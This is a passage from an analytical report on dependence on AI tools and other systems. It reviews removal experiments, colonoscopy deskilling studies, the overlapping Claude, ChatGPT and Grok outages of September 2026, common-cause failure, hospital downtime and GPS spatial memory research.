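*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June. Over the same period, the share of GLM models, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7 percent. The article concludes that Anthropic customers switched to GLM during the ban.

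Its daily figures suggest a different cause. In the three days after the withdrawal, GLM traffic was below its usual level. It jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.2, which cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5. Many of these developers might have tried it even without the withdrawal. Anthropic's traffic also rose, from about 4.6 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in the week before Fable 5 came out to about 5.6 trillion at the end of June. Anthropic's share shrank because total traffic grew faster. People use OpenRouter partly because it makes switching between models easy, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of companies that have built their work around one supplier.

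### Losing the best model and losing all of them

Most Italian users lost the only general chatbot they had, whereas Fable 5 users could still use the second-best model, Opus 4.8. Hua's result therefore shows how much the difference between those two models mattered to developers' merged work. The developers may still have depended heavily on AI in general and managed well only because they had Opus 4.8. They had also had Fable 5 for just three days, too short a time to forget old methods, cut staff or take on projects that only the new model could handle. Withdrawing a model that people had used for a year would be a much harder test.

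The organizations that lost Mythos 5 probably had more at stake. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other, so these users had no equal replacement. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what they lost. Some American organizations regained the model up to five days before the others, so researchers could compare how many confirmed flaws each group found per day before the withdrawal, during it and in those five days. The government chose which organizations regained access first, which could bias the comparison, and five days is a short period to measure. The organizations would also need to share records of staff hours and the other models they used, because a team that worked weekends to find as many flaws as before would otherwise appear to have lost nothing.

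## Experiments and clinical studies in which the AI was taken away

Researchers can use an outage or a ban to see how far output falls, but they have to look in old records, if any exist, for a baseline of how people performed without AI. In removal experiments, they can measure that baseline themselves. Some researchers randomly give an AI tool to one group and withhold it from another, then test both groups without it. Others measure the same people before they get the tool and again when it is turned off.

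People may do badly without the tool for three reasons. They may have lost ability, so they couldn't do the work as well as before even if they tried. They may be putting in less effort because unaided work now feels slow or pointless. Or they may have planned their work around the tool and need time to plan it again. Rewarding good work should reduce a shortfall caused by low effort, and a few days to reorganize should reduce one caused by disrupted plans. Neither would restore lost ability, which would return only with practice.

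### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. One group had a sidebar with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had access to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a solution. Each session lasted about 15 minutes. Near the end, the researchers removed the chatbot, and both groups did three more problems alone.

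| Trial | People analyzed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer of these last problems in all three trials. It also gave up more often, but in the second and largest trial that difference could be due to chance.

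The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could meet this requirement by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. The second trial screened people with a pretest before anyone had the chatbot, and it lost about 12 percent of each group. The gap in solved problems was 6 points in the second trial, compared with 17 in the first.

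Participants knew that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by skipping a problem. The skip rate is therefore a reasonable measure of willingness to try, but a poor guide to behavior at work, where a manager may notice an unfinished task. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, which accounts for part of the gap between the groups. Among the fraction problems that people attempted, the AI group got 71 percent right and the control group 83 percent in the first trial. In the second, the figures were 79 and 83 percent. Some of the AI group's extra errors may also come from low effort, since careless answers didn't reduce pay either.

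### Which users did worse

After the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The pretest scores below were calculated from the published changes between pretest and final test.

| Group | People | Solved at pretest | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
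| Used AI for hints or explanations | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |

The harm seems to fall on people who asked for answers, though Liu and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish a cause. People chose how to use the chatbot, and those who ignored it (last row) finished 12 points ahead of the control group, even though both groups worked unaided. The people who ignored it were probably keener or more confident to begin with, and a pretest of three easy problems is too short to detect that.

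Random assignment still supports the average loss of 6 points across the whole AI group. The chatbot lowered users' scores by about 7 points each if it harmed them all equally, or by about 10 points each among those who asked for answers if it harmed only them. People who asked for answers did worse than the control group on either assumption, but the trial can't show whether asking for hints was harmless.

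### Lost skill or missed practice?

The control group's score is a demanding baseline, because its members had just spent ten minutes practicing. One of the three final problems in both fraction trials, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been a practice problem. People in the control group had solved it a few minutes earlier or had seen the solution after getting it wrong, while many chatbot users had presumably only copied the answer.

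People who practice with AI can fall behind those who practice alone even if they lose no ability. For example, two people might each start out able to solve 60 out of 100 problems. After one practices alone and the other practices with a chatbot, the first can solve 75 and the second 65. The chatbot user is now 10 problems behind, despite solving 5 more than before.

In the second trial, the AI group as a whole scored about 4 points lower at the end than on the pretest. But the final problems were harder, so even this drop doesn't show that people lost ability. Liu and colleagues could test whether the chatbot reduced ability or only deprived people of practice by adding a group that spends the practice period on something unrelated. If that group did as badly as the chatbot users, the lack of practice would explain the result.

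Missed practice also seems the best explanation for the results in schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, some of whom Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4. Those students did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. Another group used a version that withheld direct answers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that this group scored only 0.01 standard deviations below students without AI on the exam, while the group with plain GPT-4 scored 0.19 below. (A standard deviation is the typical distance between a student's score and the average.) Programmers can miss practice in the same way. In a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin, summarized in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), programmers with AI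 learned less about a software library that was new to them.

Access to AI can also improve what people do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also lists an experiment in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised unaided scores by 0.34 standard deviations on an exam that rewarded good performance. Restricted tutoring produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance, so withholding help isn't always better for learning.

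A manager can't easily tell from someone's output with AI how that person would cope without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when AI was available. Those who had used it solved 3.42 items a minute afterwards, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Forecasts based on the AI users' speed during that period overestimated their later speed by an average of 0.22 items a minute. Participants chose whether to use AI, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure harm. The forecasts would still mislead a company estimating how much its staff could do without AI.

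### Expecting help that doesn't come

Liu and colleagues told the AI group in advance that the chatbot would be unavailable for some problems, whereas an outage surprises people who were counting on the tool. In a small 2026 laboratory experiment that came closer to an outage, researchers gave 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest timed tests in verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning and writing. One group had no AI, a second had ChatGPT throughout, and a third expected ChatGPT but lost it to a fake technical fault.

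In the preliminary results, students who lost ChatGPT wrote significantly less and took longer than students who had never expected to have it. Their ability can hardly have declined during a single session, so this result is better evidence of a disrupted strategy or reduced effort than of lost skill. They may also have spent some of the extra time waiting for the tool to return.

Verbal scores did not differ between the groups, and ChatGPT clearly helped only with the quantitative questions. The lack of a verbal difference means little, because with about 24 students per group the experiment would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more, far larger than most of the effects in the learning studies.

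Afterwards, the researchers offered everyone a chance to improve their answers with a supposedly advanced AI model that secretly gave wrong answers. Students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own answers with the model's. If this holds up in a larger experiment, the harm from an outage could continue after the service returns. Counting finished tasks would not reveal this harm, because a worker who accepts a bad answer still finishes the task.

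### Four days without language models

Participants in a 15-minute experiment have no time to reorganize. Those in the four-day diary study by Oh and colleagues had a little longer, and they postponed tasks and lowered their standards.

The interviews show why some of the usual fallbacks were unattractive. Participants thought asking for help would burden their colleagues. One feared looking like a "finger prince" or "finger princess", Korean slang for people who ask others for things they could easily look up. Another would normally have switched from ChatGPT to Grok for a second opinion rather than ask a person. But two participants who did turn to people found them more helpful than the models. Web search had come to feel laborious because users had to choose keywords and combine the results themselves. One participant worked overtime or rearranged her schedule to make up for the slower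 pace.

In output data, overtime would hide a loss and postponed work would exaggerate it. Participants had reason to postpone work, since they all knew the models would be back after four days. One said at the end, "I should start with them now that the study is over."

Participants also found advantages in working without AI. They understood their work better because they had to build the argument themselves, and they felt more ownership of the result. With less time for each task, they had to decide which ones mattered. One graduate student decided that learning to code without AI wasn't worth the effort because she was a researcher, not a developer, a choice that would leave her unable to code when AI is unavailable.

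Oh and colleagues think people had reorganized their work, not lost skill, which is consistent with the idea that losing the models disrupted their strategy. People could also have lowered their standards because they were putting in less effort, and the study can't rule out lost ability because nobody tested the participants' skills. The diaries also can't show how often people missed the models, because the researchers required at least five entries a day from each of ten people for four days and collected exactly the minimum of 200.

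Oh and colleagues selected participants with a dependence questionnaire, using its questions about practical dependence but not those about emotional ties. Some users do seem to have such ties. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a working paper, analyzes Reddit discussions of the worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024. It finds frustration, anxiety, jokes and attempts to cope, and concludes that emotional attachment and practical reliance overlap. People chose whether to post, so the discussions can't show how common attachment is or whether it made anyone's work worse. But someone who talks to a chatbot for company could suffer in an outage without getting less work done, and a rival service might not be an adequate replacement.

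### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The system was then active only on some dates, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The drop of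 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in doctors.

The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had achieved alone before the system arrived, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the outage identity, the drop of about 3 points from losing the tool is the sum of the gain from the tool (minus 3) and the shortfall below the baseline (6). The negative gain is surprising because an analysis of 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points.

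The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate with and without AI. The doctors' baseline for those patients would then be below 28.4 percent, and the real shortfall smaller than 6 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them already do worse on unaided examinations. Figures from Polish centers that didn't use AI in the same months would help decide between these explanations. If detection also fell there, AI was probably not the main cause.

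The patients did change, because Poland suspended its national bowel-cancer screening program on 1 January 2022 and the centers gave the free appointments to people on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have tired or hurried the doctors. But these figures leave out the screening examinations that had stopped, so their total workload may have grown much less. The change in patients is a stronger objection, because the researchers could adjust for age and sex but didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

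Chance may also have played a part. The two centers with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls, of 8 and 12 points. Rates that are unusually high over one three-month period tend to be closer to average in the next, even if nothing else changes.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost ability. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and Osmani doubts that they could lose real skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be withdrawn effort. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose something closer to a disrupted strategy. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may pay less attention to scanning each image and more to exposing every part of the bowel. This would be sensible with AI but could cause them to miss growths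 without it.

Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate before AI (0.062 per examination) and after (0.063). This is consistent with their missing mainly small growths, but the totals, about 49 and 41, are too small to settle the question. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses and said that better trials must establish whether the effect is real.

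### Norway and Japan

The closest study to a replication found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimeters, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

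| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods, but the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept part of their gain, as the customer-support workers did, only if the analysis ignores which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates each did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone, which raised the group's average. The group had also had about 17 more months of practice by the last period.

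The two studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian doctors gave up AI completely, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be real but fade once the tool is gone for good. Such fading would fit withdrawn effort or a disrupted strategy better than lost ability. An ordinary outage is more like the Polish case, because users lose the tool for a few hours and expect it back.

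*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, covers three years at one Japanese center where half the examination rooms had AI. In 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before AI arrived kept improving, while the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the result reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

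A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the detection rate is an incomplete measure of what doctors gain from AI and lose when it is off, because it counts a tiny adenoma the same as a dangerous one.

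### Can minutes show anything about years?

A short experiment can show that people hand over their work when they can, learn less as a result and give up sooner afterwards, but not how fast an established skill fades. If every session lowered people's scores by the 6 points seen in the second fraction trial, and the losses added up, the average participant would be unable to solve any of the problems after 13 sessions. The effect might equally be gone the next morning. Liu and colleagues warn that it could accumulate over months or years, but they tested people immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether it lasts even a few hours.

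The multi-week evidence is mixed. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, people checked claims with AI over several weeks, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it fell from week to week. This is a warning sign, but a test given right after AI use can't distinguish fading ability from growing reluctance to think without help. Testing people on a day when they hadn't used AI would be more informative.

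The colonoscopy studies cover months or years, but doctors using the AI still steer the camera, watch the video and decide what each growth is. In Poland, almost half of the later examinations were done without AI, so the doctors never stopped practicing unaided. Someone who gives every programming task to a coding agent may get no practice, so the absence of decline in Norwegian or Japanese doctors is weak evidence that this person would keep their skills.

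To find out, researchers would have to assign people to use AI or not for many months, then test them at least a day after their last use. Paying half of them for correct answers would show how much of any shortfall was due to low effort. Working without AI for several days would then give people time to reorganize, and regular retests would show how quickly they recovered. Nobody appears to have run such a trial with chatbots, so the best evidence on skill after years of automation still comes from older technologies such as autopilot, whose effects on manual flying researchers have measured by testing pilots' skills.

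## When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together, and whether organizations could carry on

On Thursday 3 September 2026, people who lost one chatbot could not easily switch to another. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, all had problems that morning, and the problems overlapped for at least half an hour.

### The morning, service by service

| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | What failed | What apparently still worked | Company's explanation |
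|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5; Fable and Mythos 5 and 5.1 | Sonnet 5, except for 22 minutes | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | Website, phone apps, Grok on X, both American APIs | The European API | An outage at a Memphis data center |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17 or 9:55 | Access for some users | Access for other users | A routing error |

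ChatGPT's outage has two end times because OpenAI said it had put a fix in place at about 8:17, but its status page then recorded more errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) says OpenAI resolved the problem at 9:55. The choice of end time affects how long all three services had problems at once. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated an overlap of 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's problems to the end of Anthropic's. If ChatGPT recovered at 8:17, the overlap was 34 minutes.

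The outages were partial, even over the longer period of 93 minutes. By 8:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing at Anthropic, according to the status log in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Anthropic never listed Sonnet 5, another Claude model, as affected by the main incident, though IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) records a separate 22-minute problem that day. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages* reports that SpaceXAI's European API kept running. None of the three companies seems to have published the share of requests that failed, so we don't know how many people lost access.

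Some headlines listed Google's Gemini as a fourth failure. Users reported problems, but Google never confirmed an outage, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Google's cloud service history showed no Gemini incident that day. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) puts Gemini's trouble between 7:45 and 8:15 Pacific time, almost exactly the half hour of OpenAI's routing error. ChatGPT users switching to Gemini may have slowed it down, or people may have blamed the wrong service. I count Gemini as a working fallback that was perhaps a bit slow.

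### Did the failures have a shared cause?

SpaceXAI confirmed that an outage at its "Memphis compute center" had taken Grok down and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers. It didn't name the partners or explain what caused the outage. Anthropic blamed infrastructure without saying whose, and declined to comment to WIRED.

Anthropic is an obvious candidate for one of those partners. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and a newer site, Colossus II. Anthropic also rents computers from other companies, which could explain why some Claude models failed while Sonnet 5 mostly kept working. But if Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, a fault confined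 to that building shouldn't have stopped Grok. It would have had to spread further or start at a site both companies use. A shared failure in Memphis is the most likely explanation for the Claude and Grok outages, but neither company has confirmed it.

ChatGPT's failure while Claude was down is only limited evidence that the two outages were linked, because some overlap is likely by chance. Wu's registry of AI disruptions lists 175 at OpenAI over about 15,600 hours, during which Anthropic had 838 hours of disruption. If the two companies' failures were unrelated, about nine of OpenAI's disruptions would still be expected to begin during an Anthropic one (175 × 838 ÷ 15,600).

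The reports of trouble with Claude and Grok came within seven minutes of each other, a much closer match. If Grok fails as often as OpenAI's services, any given Claude disruption has about a 1 in 380 chance of a match this close. However, the registry lists 303 Anthropic disruptions, so about one such match should occur by chance. The rental contract and the apology are better evidence than the timing that the failures were connected.

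OpenAI's failure started 80 minutes after Anthropic's. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports a theory among users on X that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is possible, since ChatGPT had run short of capacity on a busy morning in February. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, and its routing failure on 12 February came from a faulty update, not a surge. A surge could also have exposed a hidden routing fault. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many requests it received between 6:23 and 7:43, compared with other Thursdays.

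Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare, which filters and forwards traffic for a large share of the world's websites, told ITPro that its services were operating normally. A failure at one of the big internet companies would usually be the first suspected cause.

### Why a second supplier may add little

When several services fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose two chatbots are each down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year. A company that can switch between them would then spend 99 percent less time without a chatbot than one that relies on either alone.

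Now suppose that a fifth of each chatbot's downtime comes from a supplier they share. The supplier's failures take both down for 0.2 percent of the time, and independent failures overlap for a little more. If p is the share of time that each service is down and β is the fraction of that downtime with a shared cause, then approximately

P(both down) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Both services down | Hours per year |
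|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.06% | 5 |
| 20% | 0.21% | 18 |
| 100% | 1% | 88 |

Even if β is only 5 percent, the two services are down together about six times as often as they would be if their failures were independent. Adding a third chatbot that uses the same supplier hardly helps. At β = 20 percent, it would reduce the total time they are all down together from 18.1 hours a year to 17.5. A company would gain far more by replacing one of its two chatbots with one that has different suppliers.

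Customers can't work out β for themselves. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies can't assess their risk when several providers fail together and nobody establishes why. A customer with contracts at both Anthropic and SpaceXAI might have believed, perhaps correctly, that the two services were independent.

The formula also leaves out overload. If users of a failed service all move to another one, the first failure makes a second more likely, even when the two companies share no supplier.

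### The Cloudflare failure of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, many people couldn't reach ChatGPT, Claude or X because all three sent their web traffic through Cloudflare, which had an outage. The models themselves could have been working normally.

Cloudflare published its explanation, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the same day. Engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which caused it to return duplicate entries. Cloudflare's system for detecting automated visitors uses those entries to build a file, which it sends to machines across the network every few minutes. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, which then crashed. The outage began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and service was back to normal at 17:06.

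Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page went down at the same time even though it ran on separate infrastructure. The timing was a coincidence. Engineers with full access to their own systems misread two simultaneous failures, so outsiders comparing status pages on 3 September should be cautious too.

The Cloudflare case also shows that a company can choose two AI suppliers with different models, owners and data centers and still lose both at once. To find the shared dependency, the company would have had to trace all the infrastructure between each service and its users, including parts unrelated to AI.

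### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | What it needs | Its weakness on 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Accounts, permission to share data, prompts that work on both models | ChatGPT failed while Claude and Grok were still down |
| Another model from the same company | A model that doesn't share the fault, and software that lets users pick it | Sonnet 5 had a short failure of its own |
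| A model on the organization's own machines | Suitable hardware, staff to maintain it, good enough answers | None from the outage itself |
| A manual procedure | Current instructions, people who have practiced them, enough staff | None from the outage itself |
| Waiting | Work with no deadline that day | Nobody could say how long it would last |

Switching is easiest for someone typing questions into a chat window. Ticong points out that software that calls one company's API can't switch to another company's automatically unless engineers have already programmed it to. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to test whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for an engineer. This would also work as a small removal experiment if the organization recorded how much people produced.

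Organizations can be affected by an outage at a supplier they never chose. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, was disrupted for two hours and 14 minutes on 3 September. Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026) shows that Cursor attributed the disruption to Anthropic. Programmers could presumably have switched to another company's model, but the incident also affected Cursor's automations, which run unattended and so would have needed a substitute chosen in advance.

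Duke University's technology office kept a public log of the morning's outages, *AI* (2026). The office confirmed at 8:11 Pacific time that ChatGPT was failing and added Claude at 8:29, two hours after Claude's problems had begun. It also listed DukeGPT, the university's own AI service, as affected. An in-house chatbot can't serve as a fallback if it sends its questions to the same outside models. The office posted where to get help and how to report problems, but it didn't suggest anything else people could use. Staff may have received advice elsewhere, or the office may have judged that people could wait.

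Official surveys cover reliance on outside suppliers better than what happens when those suppliers fail. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed nearly 120 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). A third of the firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17 percent in 2022. Three companies accounted for 44 percent of the model suppliers that firms named, and for 73 percent of the cloud suppliers. The cloud figure is more worrying for common-cause failure, since two firms with different models may well share a cloud. The survey is two years old, and reliance on outside models has probably grown since.

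I know of no official survey of how many organizations have practiced working without their AI tools. Some regulators require tested plans for the loss of important suppliers, but that doesn't show the plans work. Hospitals provide better evidence because they have long had written procedures for computer failures and have often had to use them.

### Hospitals without their computers

Hospital staff use electronic records to order tests, read results and check which drugs a patient should get. When the system fails, they are supposed to switch to a downtime procedure, typically with paper forms and messengers. The inspector general of the US health department surveyed 400 hospitals for *Hospitals Largely Reported Addressing Requirements for EHR Contingency Plans* (2016). Almost all had a written contingency plan, and about two thirds reported that their plan covered all four elements examined,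 including a procedure for testing and revising it. More than half had experienced an unplanned disruption, and about a quarter of those reported delays in patient care.

These are the hospitals' own answers about their plans. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, looked at what staff did during downtime. They searched 80,381 reports of safety problems and found 76 that staff had explicitly linked to computer downtime. Nearly half concerned laboratory tests, where a sample or result could be assigned to the wrong patient or to none. In 46 percent of the 76 reports, staff hadn't followed the downtime procedure or the hospital had none. Only 28 percent described staff carrying out a procedure successfully.

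People file safety reports when something goes wrong, so the reports leave out uneventful periods on paper forms, and we can't conclude from them that procedures fail half the time. The study also didn't measure practice, so it doesn't show whether more of it would have helped. But it does show that a written plan is weak evidence that staff can work without the usual system. A nurse who joined after the hospital went electronic, for example, may never have filled in the paper form.

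Longer failures do measurable harm. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2023) linked a database of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment, to the insurance records of older Americans. Attacked hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients in the first week. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. Ransomware can disable almost everything at once for weeks, which is a far greater loss than going without a chatbot for a morning.

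An overwhelmed hospital usually falls back on the hospital next door, which is the equivalent of switching vendors. In May 2021 ransomware hit a hospital group in San Diego for about a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared the four weeks before the attack with its first four weeks at two nearby emergency departments that the attackers hadn't touched. Daily patient numbers rose by 15 percent and ambulance arrivals by 35 percent. The two departments coped, but their own patients faced longer waits, with the median time in the waiting room rising from 21 minutes to 31. Some people suspect that ChatGPT had a similar influx from other services on 3 September, but in San Diego researchers could count the new arrivals.

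Sending patients to a neighboring hospital also assumes that its systems are working. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully and colleagues used internet scans to check the systems of 2,232 American hospitals and found failures at 759 of them, or 34 percent. More than half of the failed services were back within six hours. The scans covered only systems visible from outside, so they couldn't measure how many patients waited longer or how well the paper forms worked.

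### "The world did not stop"

By contrast, the magazine Monitor wrote that four chatbots had failed on 3 September and that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. It joked that when Claude is down, Slovenians have to write their own code again. Nobody seems to have reported closed hospitals or halted factories. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) reports that user complaints were already falling by 8:49.

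The CrowdStrike failure grounded thousands of flights within hours, and the disruption was obvious without a statistical study. If airlines, banks and hospitals had been unable to operate without ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the failure of all three on a working Thursday should have caused similarly obvious disruption. It didn't, so few essential services seem to have depended on them from hour to hour in September 2026.

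But this was an easy test. The failures were partial, Gemini and some Claude models were still available, and most of the disruption came before 9 am in California and late in the European working day. Much of the interrupted work could wait until the afternoon. Harm can also go unnoticed. In a hospital with 200 patients, a rise in deaths from 3 to 4 in 100 means eight deaths instead of six, which no one on the wards could distinguish from normal variation. Neprash and colleagues found such a rise only by combining the records of many hospitals.

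Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for work on 3 September. A company with hourly records could compare the 80 minutes when Claude was down but ChatGPT was up with the 34 minutes when OpenAI's routing error also disrupted ChatGPT. If Claude users' output stayed steady in the first period and fell in the second, they had coped by switching to ChatGPT. However, one morning is a tiny sample, and the company would have to allow for the time of day.

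## Satellite navigation: sense of direction, and the systems that need its time signal

Chatbots had been in wide use for less than four years when three of them failed together in September 2026. The Global Positioning System (GPS) has been fully available to civilians since 1993, so people and companies have had much longer to give up the alternatives. GPS satellites broadcast precisely timed signals, and a receiver calculates its position and the exact time from when the signals of several satellites arrive. Drivers use the position, while phone networks and power companies also need the time, usually without their customers knowing. Relying on GPS could therefore weaken a person's sense of direction and leave a country's infrastructure without a fallback.

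### Do people who use GPS lose their sense of direction?

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes without GPS. In one maze, 12 paths led away from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair hid an object. They then saw the same paths in new pairs. People who had learned where a path lay relative to the landmarks could still find the object, while those who had only learned to "go left at the pyramids" tended to choose the wrong path.

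Drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives did slightly worse on their first try with the new pairs. The correlation was −0.22, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. In a second maze, they drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). These relationships are weak, since a correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in scores. With 50 people, a correlation must be about −0.28 to be significant at the 5 percent level in a standard two-sided test, and none of the correlations with lifetime GPS use is that strong. Dahmani and Bohbot count five of them as significant because they used a more lenient, one-sided test for harm.

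Thirteen of the drivers returned about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on their second try with the new pairs (correlation −0.68) and in drawing maps (−0.52). But GPS use was not correlated with the change on their first try (0.05), and the researchers examined 22 correlations in only 13 people. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this follow-up.

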